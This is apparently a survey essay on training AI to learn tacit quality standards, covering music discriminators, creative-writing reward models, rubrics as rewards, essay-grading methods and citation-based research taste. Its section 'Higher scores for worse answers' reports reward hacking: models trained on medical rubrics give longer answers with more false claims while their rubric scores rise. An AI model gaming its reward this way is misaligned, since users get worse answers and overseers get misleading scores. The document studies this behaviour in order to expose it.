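The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without making the harmony worse. It had a similar effect when Wu and colleagues switched to a version of GRPO, raising variety from 16.9 to 26.6. But doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward reduced harmony to 0.456. Removing hand-written penalties for faults such as long silences and invalid output led the program to produce sequences that weren't valid chords.

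Twelve experienced musicians also played with three versions of the program. They rated GAPT significantly higher than an earlier system, ReaLchords, for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. One complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". ReaLchords was also trained on fewer songs and without another term that encourages variety, so the musicians' preference can't be credited to the discriminator alone.

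The same method could apply to a solo piano generator. Unlike a drift penalty, a discriminator compares the output with real music rather than the original generator, so it would learn to penalise silence if real pieces rarely contain it. But it rewards music for being typical, so it would treat an original idea much like a mistake.

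## Reward models for creative writing

Ordinary tests of reward models reveal little about whether the models have learned a tacit standard such as good writing. One answer to a factual question is often worse than another because it contains a mistake, so a model can do well on these tests by spotting mistakes. Tests of taste need texts that differ in quality but contain no obvious errors.

### Pairs of texts without mistakes

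Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a test, WritingPreferenceBench, for *Beyond Correctness*. They had 20 language models respond to requests such as one for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator. Software discarded the roughly 15% of responses that had serious grammatical errors, got facts wrong or ignored the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means good enough to publish. A pair of responses entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators favoured the same one, the scores differed by at least a point, and their lengths were not too different. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

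These conditions are looser than they sound. When three people choose between two texts, at least two always agree unless somebody calls it a tie. The lengths are also matched only loosely, with the preferred English texts averaging 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts cause much of that difference (the medians are 962 and 792), but a judge that always picked the longer text would probably still beat chance.

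The annotators also had eight hours of training, in which they learned a rubric and discussed their disagreements over 50 practice examples. The rubric includes whether characters stay consistent and whether a story shows events instead of just reporting them. Part of the standard was therefore already written down, and a model that matches the annotators may have learned little beyond the rubric.

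### One model out of seven

Four standard reward models, which output only a score, chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Fourteen general language models, used as judges without training for the task, averaged 53.9%. But one reward model from the RM-R1 family, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, reached 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues suggest that judging subjective quality may require this kind of reasoning.

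| Reward model | Reasons in writing first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |

The full results give that idea little support. The two smaller RM-R1 models are the same size and both reason in writing, yet their English scores differ by 25 points, so most of the top score must come from something else, perhaps the network that RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B started from. RM-Mistral-7B, which does not reason, scored as well in English as the largest RM-R1 model. Among the general language models, OpenAI's o3 scored only 48.1% in English on a high reasoning setting, while the best, Doubao-1.5-Pro,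 scored 68.7% without a special reasoning mode. With 1,200 pairs, the sampling error is little more than a point, so it cannot account for the 81.8% score, but that score is a single result whose cause is unknown.

The results also probably contain a row copied by mistake. The English scores for AceMath-7B, a model built to grade mathematics, and for the much larger Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are identical in seven of the eight genres and one point apart in the other. Two unrelated models would almost never match so closely. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) has since reprinted the Skywork figures. Leaving out both rows raises the 52.7% average only to 54.7%, so the ordinary reward models still did poorly. The claim that larger models do no better is less secure, because in English it depends on the Skywork row.

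Ying and colleagues also stress how much accuracy varied by genre. AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, but these percentages are consistent with 2 of 11 pairs and 8 of 13, and results from such small samples vary widely by chance. The low scores on English scripts are less likely to be due to chance. There seem to be only 23 pairs, but 13 of the 14 general language models scored below 50% on them, and three scored 17.4%. These models probably have similar preferences in scripts, which differ from the annotators' preferences.

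### Newer models as judges

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tried newer models on 263 of the pairs. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A judge that picks whichever text comes first is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores exactly 50% on that pair. If i is the share of pairs on which this happens, then

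accuracy = i/2 + (1 − i) × accuracy on the other pairs

The last column below uses this formula to work out how good each judge was when the order made no difference to its choice.

| Judge | Accuracy | Pairs decided by order | Accuracy on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
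| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |

Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge but one of the least accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed the opposite pattern. A developer could get fairly good verdicts from it by asking twice and discarding any pair on which its verdict changed, though that would discard most of the pairs. Giving the judges written criteria raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 57.2% but did not improve the others. With so few pairs, differences of three or four points mean little, and models released since then may do better. Still, GPT-5.2 was not a good judge of writing, even though it was far more capable in general than the models of a year earlier.

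The weakness extends beyond English and Chinese. *CLIN* (2026) tested models on short Persian literary texts and found that the models' ratings of how attractive or moving a text was consistently correlated weakly with people's ratings.

### Do written reasons help?

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) allows a better test, with a larger dataset of stories from a Reddit forum where users write in response to prompts and readers vote for the stories they like. The researchers trained models as judges on 43,827 pairs of stories, and the best judge chose the more popular of two new stories 78% of the time. The best model without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 73% of the time. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained judges to write their reasons before choosing, using explanations by GPT-4.1 as examples.

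Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a training method in which reasoning did help. They trained a large judge on LitBench and treated its verdicts as the correct answers for smaller ones. One small model scored 60.0% before training, 64.7% after learning to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% when they let it reason in its own way and rewarded it for reaching the right verdict. At every size they tried, judges that reasoned were more accurate than judges that answered directly.

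Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train story-writing models, and the ranking usually reversed. In seven of eight settings, the large judge gave higher ratings to the writer trained by the judge that answered directly. At their best, the writers differed by an average of 126 Elo points, so the large judge would prefer the higher-rated one about 67% of the time. A judge's accuracy on existing stories was therefore a poor guide to how well it could train a writer.

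However, the large judge also answers directly, so it may share some of the smaller direct judges' quirks. A different model preferred the writers with the smaller direct judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons. No people read the stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories by the writer with the direct judge had the same opening line, so a high rating did not rule out the kind of over-optimisation seen in the piano generator.

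A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which came with critiques written by people. One judge chose the more popular LitBench story 66.7% of the time when rewarded only for correct verdicts. Also rewarding it for making the points a human critic would make raised this to 69.6%. On general questions, another model checked whether the judge's main arguments agreed with those of human critics. Even with guidance from critiques, 26% of the judge's correct verdicts had unreliable reasons when it was not rewarded for matching them, compared with 17% when it was.

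If written reasoning improves a judge's verdicts, it may be possible to put part of a tacit standard into words one case at a time, even if nobody can state it in general. This would fit the music teachers who can explain what is wrong with a particular bar. But better verdicts don't prove it, because writing also gives a model more steps in which to compute an answer, and the words may help that model without telling anyone else what to look for. A more direct test is to give the written reasoning to someone else and see whether their verdicts improve.

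Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested whether language models can describe a quality well enough for others to recognise it from the description. One model labelled texts according to whether they had the quality. A second model used the labelled texts to write a description of it, and the researchers checked whether that description produced the same labels on new texts. They repeated this for about 1,200 qualities with models of different sizes. The descriptions worked well for qualities that depend on a small part of the text, such as a joke ending with a surprise. For qualities that depend on the whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is coherent, they seemed likely to work as models improve. For others, including "comic voice", performance levelled off, and adding examples to the descriptions helped little.

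People agreed moderately or well on 76% of the qualities that levelled off, so many of these qualities have a fairly stable standard, even though the models could not convey it in words. A description that fails with one reader may still work with another who already understands more of the standard, so the models' failure doesn't show that no description would be enough.

### Learning from a professional's edits

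In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and professional writers then revised. They turned each revision into a pairwise comparison in which the edited version counts as better, so they could avoid asking experts for general criteria. The writers also scored the paragraphs before and after editing, but did not have to explain the scores.

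An edit is useful evidence because it is both a demonstration and a comparison. Two separate stories differ in plot, characters and nearly every sentence, so a verdict on which is better doesn't show which differences mattered. An edited paragraph keeps most of its content, so the improvement must lie in what the writer changed. This may be why a fairly small network could learn from only 1,000 of the edited paragraphs. When the researchers applied a writer's edits one at a time, the network's median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although it had not been trained on partly edited paragraphs.

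To test the judge, nine professional writers ranked sets of three texts: a model's first draft, a random revision by another model, and whichever of 20 revisions the judge scored highest. The judge and the writers agreed on which of two texts was better 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the judge's scores were more than a point apart on a 10-point scale. Writers preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the gap was less than half a point, but 80% of the time when it was more than three points. The size of the gap can therefore help users decide when to ask a person.

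The judge's results on existing datasets are more mixed. It averaged 74.3% across five of them, including 99.8% on one that compares human writing with AI writing. A program that only detects AI text got 100% on the same pairs, so the judge's score there is little evidence of taste. Without that dataset, its average is 68%. The judge did fairly well at telling award-winning authors from trained writers imitating them (67.3%), but it scored only 51.0% on comparisons decided by members of the public.

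### Upvotes, readership and other sources

Votes and readership figures are much cheaper than expert edits, but they also depend on things other than quality. To correct for some of this, Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, because early stories get more time to collect votes. They also removed pairs until the winner was equally likely to be the longer or the shorter story. This filtering helped more than extra data, since a small judge trained on a much larger set without the timing rule levelled off at about 65%.

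The filtered votes still reflect the taste of one forum. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. They had GPT models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked paid online workers to compare the stories their judge ranked best and worst for each prompt. The workers preferred the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%, a small margin for the two extremes of 64 stories. The workers may have had different tastes from Reddit's voters, or the judge may have been less reliable on AI stories because it was trained on human ones.

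*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines several sources into about 100,000 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair labelled as better. In about 6,000 pairs, the better story is the one with more readers on a Chinese website. About 30,000 pairs match a human story with a version that a model deliberately damaged, for example by changing the ending. Another 10,000 or so compare two AI continuations of a human story, one of them written with access to the real continuation. In the rest, more than half of the total, a language model chose the better text.

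In their test, a judge picks the best of four stories, so guessing gives 25%. Their own judge scored 75.0% and GPT-4o 66.3%, while the judge trained on edits scored 24.0%. If the three rejected stories are equally good, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that GPT-4o would pick the better story in about 86% of two-way comparisons, far above language models' accuracy on WritingPreferenceBench. One likely reason is that four language models voted on most of the correct answers before people checked them. The judge trained on edits learned from single paragraphs and mostly from the faults of AI prose, which may not help much when AI wrote all four stories.

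| Dataset | Who decided | Pairs | What else the verdicts may reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Trained annotators | 1,800 | The rubric, and length |
| Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu | Professional writers, by editing | 1,282 | Faults typical of AI prose |
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit voters | 43,827 for training | Humour, and one forum's taste |
| Xia and colleagues | Readers, assumptions and language models | About 100,000 for training | What language models prefer |

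### Experts and general readers

More votes would not solve the problem if the public and experts want different things. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts of up to 450 words in which trained writers and AI models imitated 50 well-known authors. Readers chose the better of two excerpts without knowing who had written them. The 28 expert readers had studied creative writing at leading American universities, and the 516 general readers were college-educated.

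The researchers report odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they are. The experts' ratio for quality was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. But that ratio divides the odds of an AI excerpt winning by the odds of a human one winning. Since one wins whenever the other loses, the ratio is the square of the AI excerpt's odds of winning. The table converts the ratios into shares of choices.

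| Readers | Chose AI that had instructions and examples | Chose AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% |

When the models had only instructions and a few examples, experts clearly preferred the human writers and general readers preferred the AI. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar split. Experts preferred human writing 82.7% of the time, while other readers preferred it 44.0% of the time. When explaining their choices, the experts said more than the other readers about the narrator's point of view and the characters' inner lives, and pointed to the words that created an effect.

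The two groups also differed in inter-rater agreement. A common measure is kappa (κ), which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For quality, it was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers. If both options are equally popular overall, a model that gives everyone the same verdict can match an individual reader's choices at most

(1 + √κ) / 2

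of the time. That is 82% for these experts and 64% for these general readers. The judge trained on edits, which agreed with a different group of professional writers 66% of the time, probably still had room to improve. A judge that predicted an individual general reader 60% of the time would be close to its limit.

Averaging the votes of many general readers would cancel out much of their disagreement, but here it would produce a reliable preference for writing that the experts rejected. A reward model trained on those votes would push the model it trains towards that writing. This doesn't make the general readers wrong, and a publisher of popular fiction might reasonably want their preferences, so a developer has to decide whose standard to use before collecting the data.

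The experts may also have been partly reacting to signs of AI. They were less likely to choose excerpts that a detection program rated as machine-written, while the rating had little effect on general readers' choices. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect on experts. Training the models on an author's complete works removed most of these signs, and the program flagged only 3% of the resulting excerpts, compared with 97% before. Experts then chose the AI excerpts slightly more often than those by the trained writers. This training used no reward model, and nobody had to say what made the author's writing good. For short excerpts in a known author's style, a large set of demonstrations taught the models much of what instructions and a few examples had not.

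## Experts' written criteria as training material: business proposals and rubrics

If experts can describe part of their standard, a developer could give a model the description instead of collecting thousands of verdicts. The results so far depend heavily on the task. Written criteria made one model worse at predicting how experts would score business proposals, but in medicine and science they have worked fairly well for training models.

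### Nine experts explain their scores

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, had scored the proposals on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need, market size and competitive advantage. Each expert then filled in a questionnaire about their background, how they scored each dimension, and why they scored several example proposals as they did.

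The researchers tried to make LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, predict each expert's exact scores. One version had a few proposals that the expert had scored in its prompt, and another was fine-tuned (trained further) on the expert's scores. They also tried *model editing*, which changes selected weights so that the model answers particular cases differently but otherwise behaves as before. The first edited version used a few scored examples and the expert's background, the second added the stated criteria, and the third also added the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each version gave exactly the expert's score.

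| Expert | Unchanged model | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuned on scores | Edited, background only | Edited, with criteria | Edited, with criteria and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 42 | 34 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| B | 23 | 44 | 44 | 32 | 29 | 26 |
| C | 2 | 11 | 29 | 23 | 21 | 23 |
| D | 9 | 30 | 46 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| E | 18 | 23 | 22 | 23 | 19 | 19 |
| F | 15 | 23 | 28 | 28 | 27 | 25 |
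| G | 15 | 19 | 31 | 32 | 18 | 22 |
| H | 14 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 31 | 27 |
| I | 14 | 22 | 34 | 39 | 34 | 26 |
| Average | 16 | 27 | 33 | 29 | 26 | 24 |

Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, made no difference for D and helped slightly for A. The largest fall was 13 points, for G. When the reasoning was added as well, accuracy was again lower than with the background alone for seven experts, unchanged for one and higher for one. Even with this extra text, the edited model was more accurate than the unedited one for every expert.

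Some of these falls are tiny. The exact percentages are consistent with test sets of roughly 40 to 150 scores per expert, which would make C's fall one answer, E's two and G's eight. If the criteria made no difference, at least seven of the eight changes would go in the same direction by chance about 7% of the time. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that the criteria did not help, but weaker evidence that they did harm.

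The experts' scores were more useful than their descriptions. Fine-tuning on scores beat editing with criteria for every expert except A and I, with a 26-point lead for D. This comparison is rough because Lin and colleagues seem to have used different test sets for different methods. For expert C, the figures for the unchanged and edited models are multiples of 1/43, while the figures for the other two methods are multiples of 1/55.

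Fine-tuning may also have taught the model little more than how often each expert gives each score. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of always guessing an expert's most common score. There are also signs that the model and the experts used the scale differently. Across the editing experiments, accuracy for innovativeness averaged only 4%, which is worse than random guessing on any scale with fewer than about 25 points. Lin and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on innovativeness, need and competitive advantage to judgements that require knowledge from outside the proposal. But judging market size also requires outside knowledge, and accuracy there was 34%.

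### Why the criteria may not have helped

Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts' standards were partly tacit. They also acknowledge that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring and may have been rationalising decisions made for other reasons. *A lack of insight* (Zacharakis and Meyer, 1998) raised a similar problem with research on venture capitalists. Most studies had asked investors afterwards how they chose their investments, which assumes that they can describe their own decisions accurately.

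The experts' standards may also have changed in the meantime. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, they gave the same score only 37.5% of the time, though the sample could have been as small as eight scores. All the other scores moved by one point. Changes that small can't explain most of the model's mistakes, because even the edited model was wrong by two points or more 42% of the time.

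Model editing may also have been the wrong tool. Researchers developed it mainly to change facts, such as who holds a particular office, and a page of criteria isn't a fact with one right answer. Average accuracy rose from 16% to 22% after the first edit, but peaked at 25% after six edits and then fluctuated. The experiments didn't include putting the criteria in the prompt, which is how most people would use them. The model may also have been too small to apply the criteria, or the test sets too small to give a reliable result.

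A better experiment would distinguish between the explanations, since each predicts a different result. Half of the experts would write their criteria before scoring and half afterwards. The researchers would then put the criteria into the prompts of both a small model and a current one, and test whether an expert's own criteria help more than a colleague's.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
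| Experts rationalise their scores afterwards | Criteria written before scoring help more |
| Editing was the wrong method | Criteria in the prompt help even the small model |
| The model was too weak | Criteria help only the current model |
| There were too few data | The falls disappear with several hundred test scores per expert |
| The standard is tacit | An expert's own criteria help no more than a colleague's, even for the current model, but more of the expert's scores do help |

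The editing method is the first explanation to rule out, because testing it requires no new data. The experts also never saw what happened when the model applied their criteria. In Stockholm, Frydén heard each rule in use and could say when it was wrong. Experts who could revise their written criteria in this way would probably produce better ones.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Criteria have worked better when they apply to a single task. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of scientific ones, each with its own rubric. Experts did not write most of these rubrics. A stronger language model wrote them from a reference answer, usually with seven or eight criteria per question, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training,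 another model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. Suppose a model calculates 780 and recommends giving all of it. Gunjal and colleagues used the weights below in training.

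| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first correction should be partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Says that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting it too fast | 0.9 | No |

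An answer that recommends five times the safe dose gets a reward of 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. If the checking model misses the second half of the fourth criterion, the reward rises to 0.45. The training algorithm, GRPO, which KTH also used for its piano generator, compares the rewards of answers to the same question, so training will make this answer more likely if the others score lower.

Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the criteria and give the whole answer a score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up the weights. In another test, removing the importance labels did no harm. The criteria may therefore help mainly by showing the judge what to look for, much as words seem to help young musicians notice what is unusual in a performance.

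### When written criteria help

Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training on the same medical questions and tested the resulting models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The last three rows use the version in which the judge gives one overall score.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
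| A judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| A judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |

Here criteria were much more useful than demonstrations. But HealthBench scores answers against written criteria, which favours models trained on them. On a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't have this problem, training on rubrics brought a relative improvement of up to 7% over training on a judge's overall score. Criteria written by people did no better than those a model derived from a good answer, so for these questions much of the expertise was already in the answer. Written criteria may have helped here and not with the business proposals because a medical answer contains facts and doses that a checker can look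 for, while an innovative proposal doesn't.

Model judges, too, can benefit from criteria written by people. In *RubricBench* (2026), the accuracy of one judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, rose from 38.8% to 57.8% when it wrote its own criteria first. Across many models, replacing self-written criteria with human ones brought a further gain of about 26%. According to *RubricRAG* (2026), model-written criteria tend to miss the detailed clinical points that human authors include.

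Poor criteria can be worse than none. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that on general tests of reward models, a judge scored 87.0 without criteria but only 78.5 with criteria it wrote itself. A standard reward model scored 90.3. The judge in *RubricBench* had done badly without criteria, so adding them could raise its score more and lower it less.

Rubrics make model judges more consistent. In *Prosa* (2026), three model judges ranked 16 language models on conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When they gave overall scores, the two judges furthest apart gave only 7 models the same rank. When they used criteria chosen to separate the models, all three agreed on every rank. However, judges can agree on the wrong answer. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the wording of one rubric brought model judges closer to each other but no closer to human annotators.

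### Higher scores for worse answers

Training on a rubric can also lead to over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes: a checker that applies the rubric badly and a rubric that leaves things out.

To measure the first, they looked at criteria that the checker had just begun to count as met, and calculated how often three of the strongest models available all disagreed with it. When the checker was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used to assign rewards, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With a stronger checker, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a criterion, as in the bicarbonate example.

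The stronger checker did not solve the second problem. With the rubric, the three judges preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, scores for completeness rose by 1.1 points, while scores for factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. Around 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance encouraged long answers full of plausible claims, but they haven't tested whether changing it would help.

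All of these judges were language models, so doctors might have preferred the longer answers. But the trained model also made more incorrect claims, which doctors would probably dislike.

Researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a random selection of the criteria at each step, so the model cannot keep optimising for the same list, while *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for defects before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so they can see when a model starts to exploit those biases.

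### Sadler's objection to preset criteria

Royce Sadler, an Australian education researcher, described similar problems in university grading long before rubrics were used to train models. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues that preset criteria cannot fully capture the quality of complex work such as an essay or a design. He once collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, while a typical rubric has 6 to 12. Any usable rubric therefore leaves most of them out, and some work will be good or bad for a reason that isn't on the list. Teachers sometimes discover a criterion only when they read work that depends on it.

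He also objects to adding up the scores. Addition lets strength in one area make up for failure in another, which is how the dangerous bicarbonate answer got a third of the marks. A marker could instead require a minimum standard on certain criteria, which would give that answer no marks. Like Repp's regression on piano recordings, addition also ignores combinations of qualities. Six criteria have 15 possible pairs and more than 40 larger combinations.

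Sadler proposes a demanding test of any set of criteria. Nobody should be able to find outstanding work that fails to excel on all of them, or mediocre work that does well on every one. The medical rubrics seem to fail the second half of this test, since training produced answers that scored higher on the criteria but were apparently worse.

Newer rubrics address some of his objections. Criteria written for a single question can be much more specific than a general list, and a judge that gives one overall score doesn't have to add up scores for separate criteria. But these criteria are still written before the answer, so they can't cover every way it might be good or bad.

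Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, and he doesn't estimate how often the problems occur. He also accepts that holistic grading has faults too. Teachers become stricter or more lenient as they work through a pile of essays, and what they know of a student can influence the grade. He observes that teachers often decide on an overall grade first, then adjust the marks for each criterion until they add up to it. This helps to explain why experts' written accounts can mislead, since the completed rubric looks like the reasoning behind a grade the teacher had already chosen.

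### Comparing essays instead of marking them

Schools and exam boards have tested an alternative called *comparative judgement*, in which examiners read two essays and choose the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns many such choices into scores. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that the company has assessed nearly 3 million pieces of writing this way since 2017.

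Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tried it with 15 examiners on English essays by 16-year-olds. They also tested a simplified mark scheme, in which examiners chose one broad level for content and another for technical accuracy instead of an exact mark. The last column below shows how strongly the results correlated with the same students' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

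| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark scheme | 1 | 149 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels only | 1 | 52 | 0.62 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | 0.71 |
| Choosing between pairs | 4 | 122 | 0.61 |
| Choosing between pairs | 10 | 304 | 0.71 |

One examiner with the simplified scheme did about as well as one with the full scheme, in a third of the time. Three examiners with the simplified scheme matched ten rounds of comparisons in about half the time. Each method had its own set of essays, so small differences between methods mean little. Still, having several examiners apply simple criteria seems to be a better use of their time than having one apply detailed criteria.

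Comparing two essays directly also seems to have no special advantage. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, converted ordinary marks from 17 examiners into artificial comparisons, treating the essay with the higher mark as the winner. The resulting scores predicted students' other English results about as well as real comparisons did. The benefit of comparative judgement came from combining many judgements and correcting for strict or lenient examiners. The same correction might help a model learn from experts who score business proposals.

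Real comparisons and average marks also ranked the essays similarly, with a correlation of 0.80. The comparisons were somewhat unreliable, so the highest correlation one could expect was about 0.85. This is evidence against the strongest version of Sadler's argument, at least for school essays, because marking with criteria and judging the whole essay gave nearly the same result. However, if examiners adjust their marks to fit an overall impression, as he describes, the two methods would agree even when the criteria contributed very little. The examiners who made the comparisons were also experienced at marking that exam, so years of using its written criteria had probably shaped what they recognised as a good essay.

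## Research judgement learned from citations, outcomes and expert review

It may take years to find out whether a research idea was worth pursuing, but researchers have to choose which ideas to pursue long before then. They call the ability to choose well *research taste*. AI systems that do research need it too. Without it, a system could run thousands of competent experiments on questions that don't matter. In AI safety, it might study a minor risk thoroughly while missing a serious one.

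Asking people to judge research is slow, and experts who scored business proposals often disagreed with their own earlier scores. Several groups have therefore looked for existing evidence of good research judgement, mainly in citation counts and records of finished work.

### Predicting citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact. They measure a paper's potential impact by the citations one would expect it to receive:

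potential impact = expected citations in year 1 + expected citations in year 2 + …

The dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million posted on the preprint server arXiv up to 2024. The two papers in a pair come from the same field and period, but one has many more citations. A language model reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. The model is trained with GRPO, the algorithm KTH used for piano music, and is rewarded for correct predictions.

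The table shows the results for their largest Qwen3 judge. An answer counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both orderings of the pair, so random guessing would score 25%.

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| More citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
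| Higher review scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| More attention online | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, with no special training for the task, scored 81.6% on the first test. With 1,000 pairs, that is effectively a tie between a fairly small model trained on citations and a much more capable general one. This suggests that strong general models can already predict fairly well what gets cited.

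Some of the improvement in other judges came from reduced position bias rather than better taste. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training, far below chance, so it must usually have chosen by position. Correcting this accounted for much of its rise to 61.9%.

The judge has learned more than which laboratories are famous. Training improved its accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points even when Tong and colleagues tested it on pairs of papers linked to the same academic, or on pairs about very similar topics. It is less clear how well its judgement transfers between fields. When trained only on computer science, the judge scored 70.9% on physics, compared with 81.2% when the training included physics. But for a judge built on another model of similar size, the scores were almost the same (79.1% and 79.4%).

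The bigger problem is that citations measure other researchers' attention. Tong and colleagues take the judge's success at predicting online attention as a sign that its taste generalises, but one would expect the same result if it had learned which topics and claims are fashionable. One of their examples compares a paper on a training algorithm with a paper, published a week later, on generating training data. The judge correctly picked the algorithm paper, reasoning that algorithms stay useful for longer in a fast-moving field. That is a sensible argument about the topics, but it would apply equally if the algorithm didn't work, and the judge can't check whether it works because it sees only titles and abstracts.

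Citations also undervalue some good work. Tong and colleagues mention papers that become influential only after many years. A careful study in a small field has few people who might cite it, and a paper showing that a popular method fails may save people a lot of time without attracting many citations.

### Rewarding ideas that nobody has tried

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train a model that proposes research. The model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It produces several ideas for each paper, and the judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, for example, an idea that beat five of the other seven would receive a reward of 5/7.

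To test the result, three other language models voted on whether the trained model's idea or the original model's had more potential. The trained model's idea won for 81.5% of 200 papers, and for 83.0% of another 200 published later than the ones it had trained on.

Most of this improvement occurred even when the judge had never been trained to predict citations. The model trained with that judge still won 73.0% of the time on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the second. An even split would be 50%, so the untrained judge accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points gained on the first set and 20.5 of the 33 on the second.

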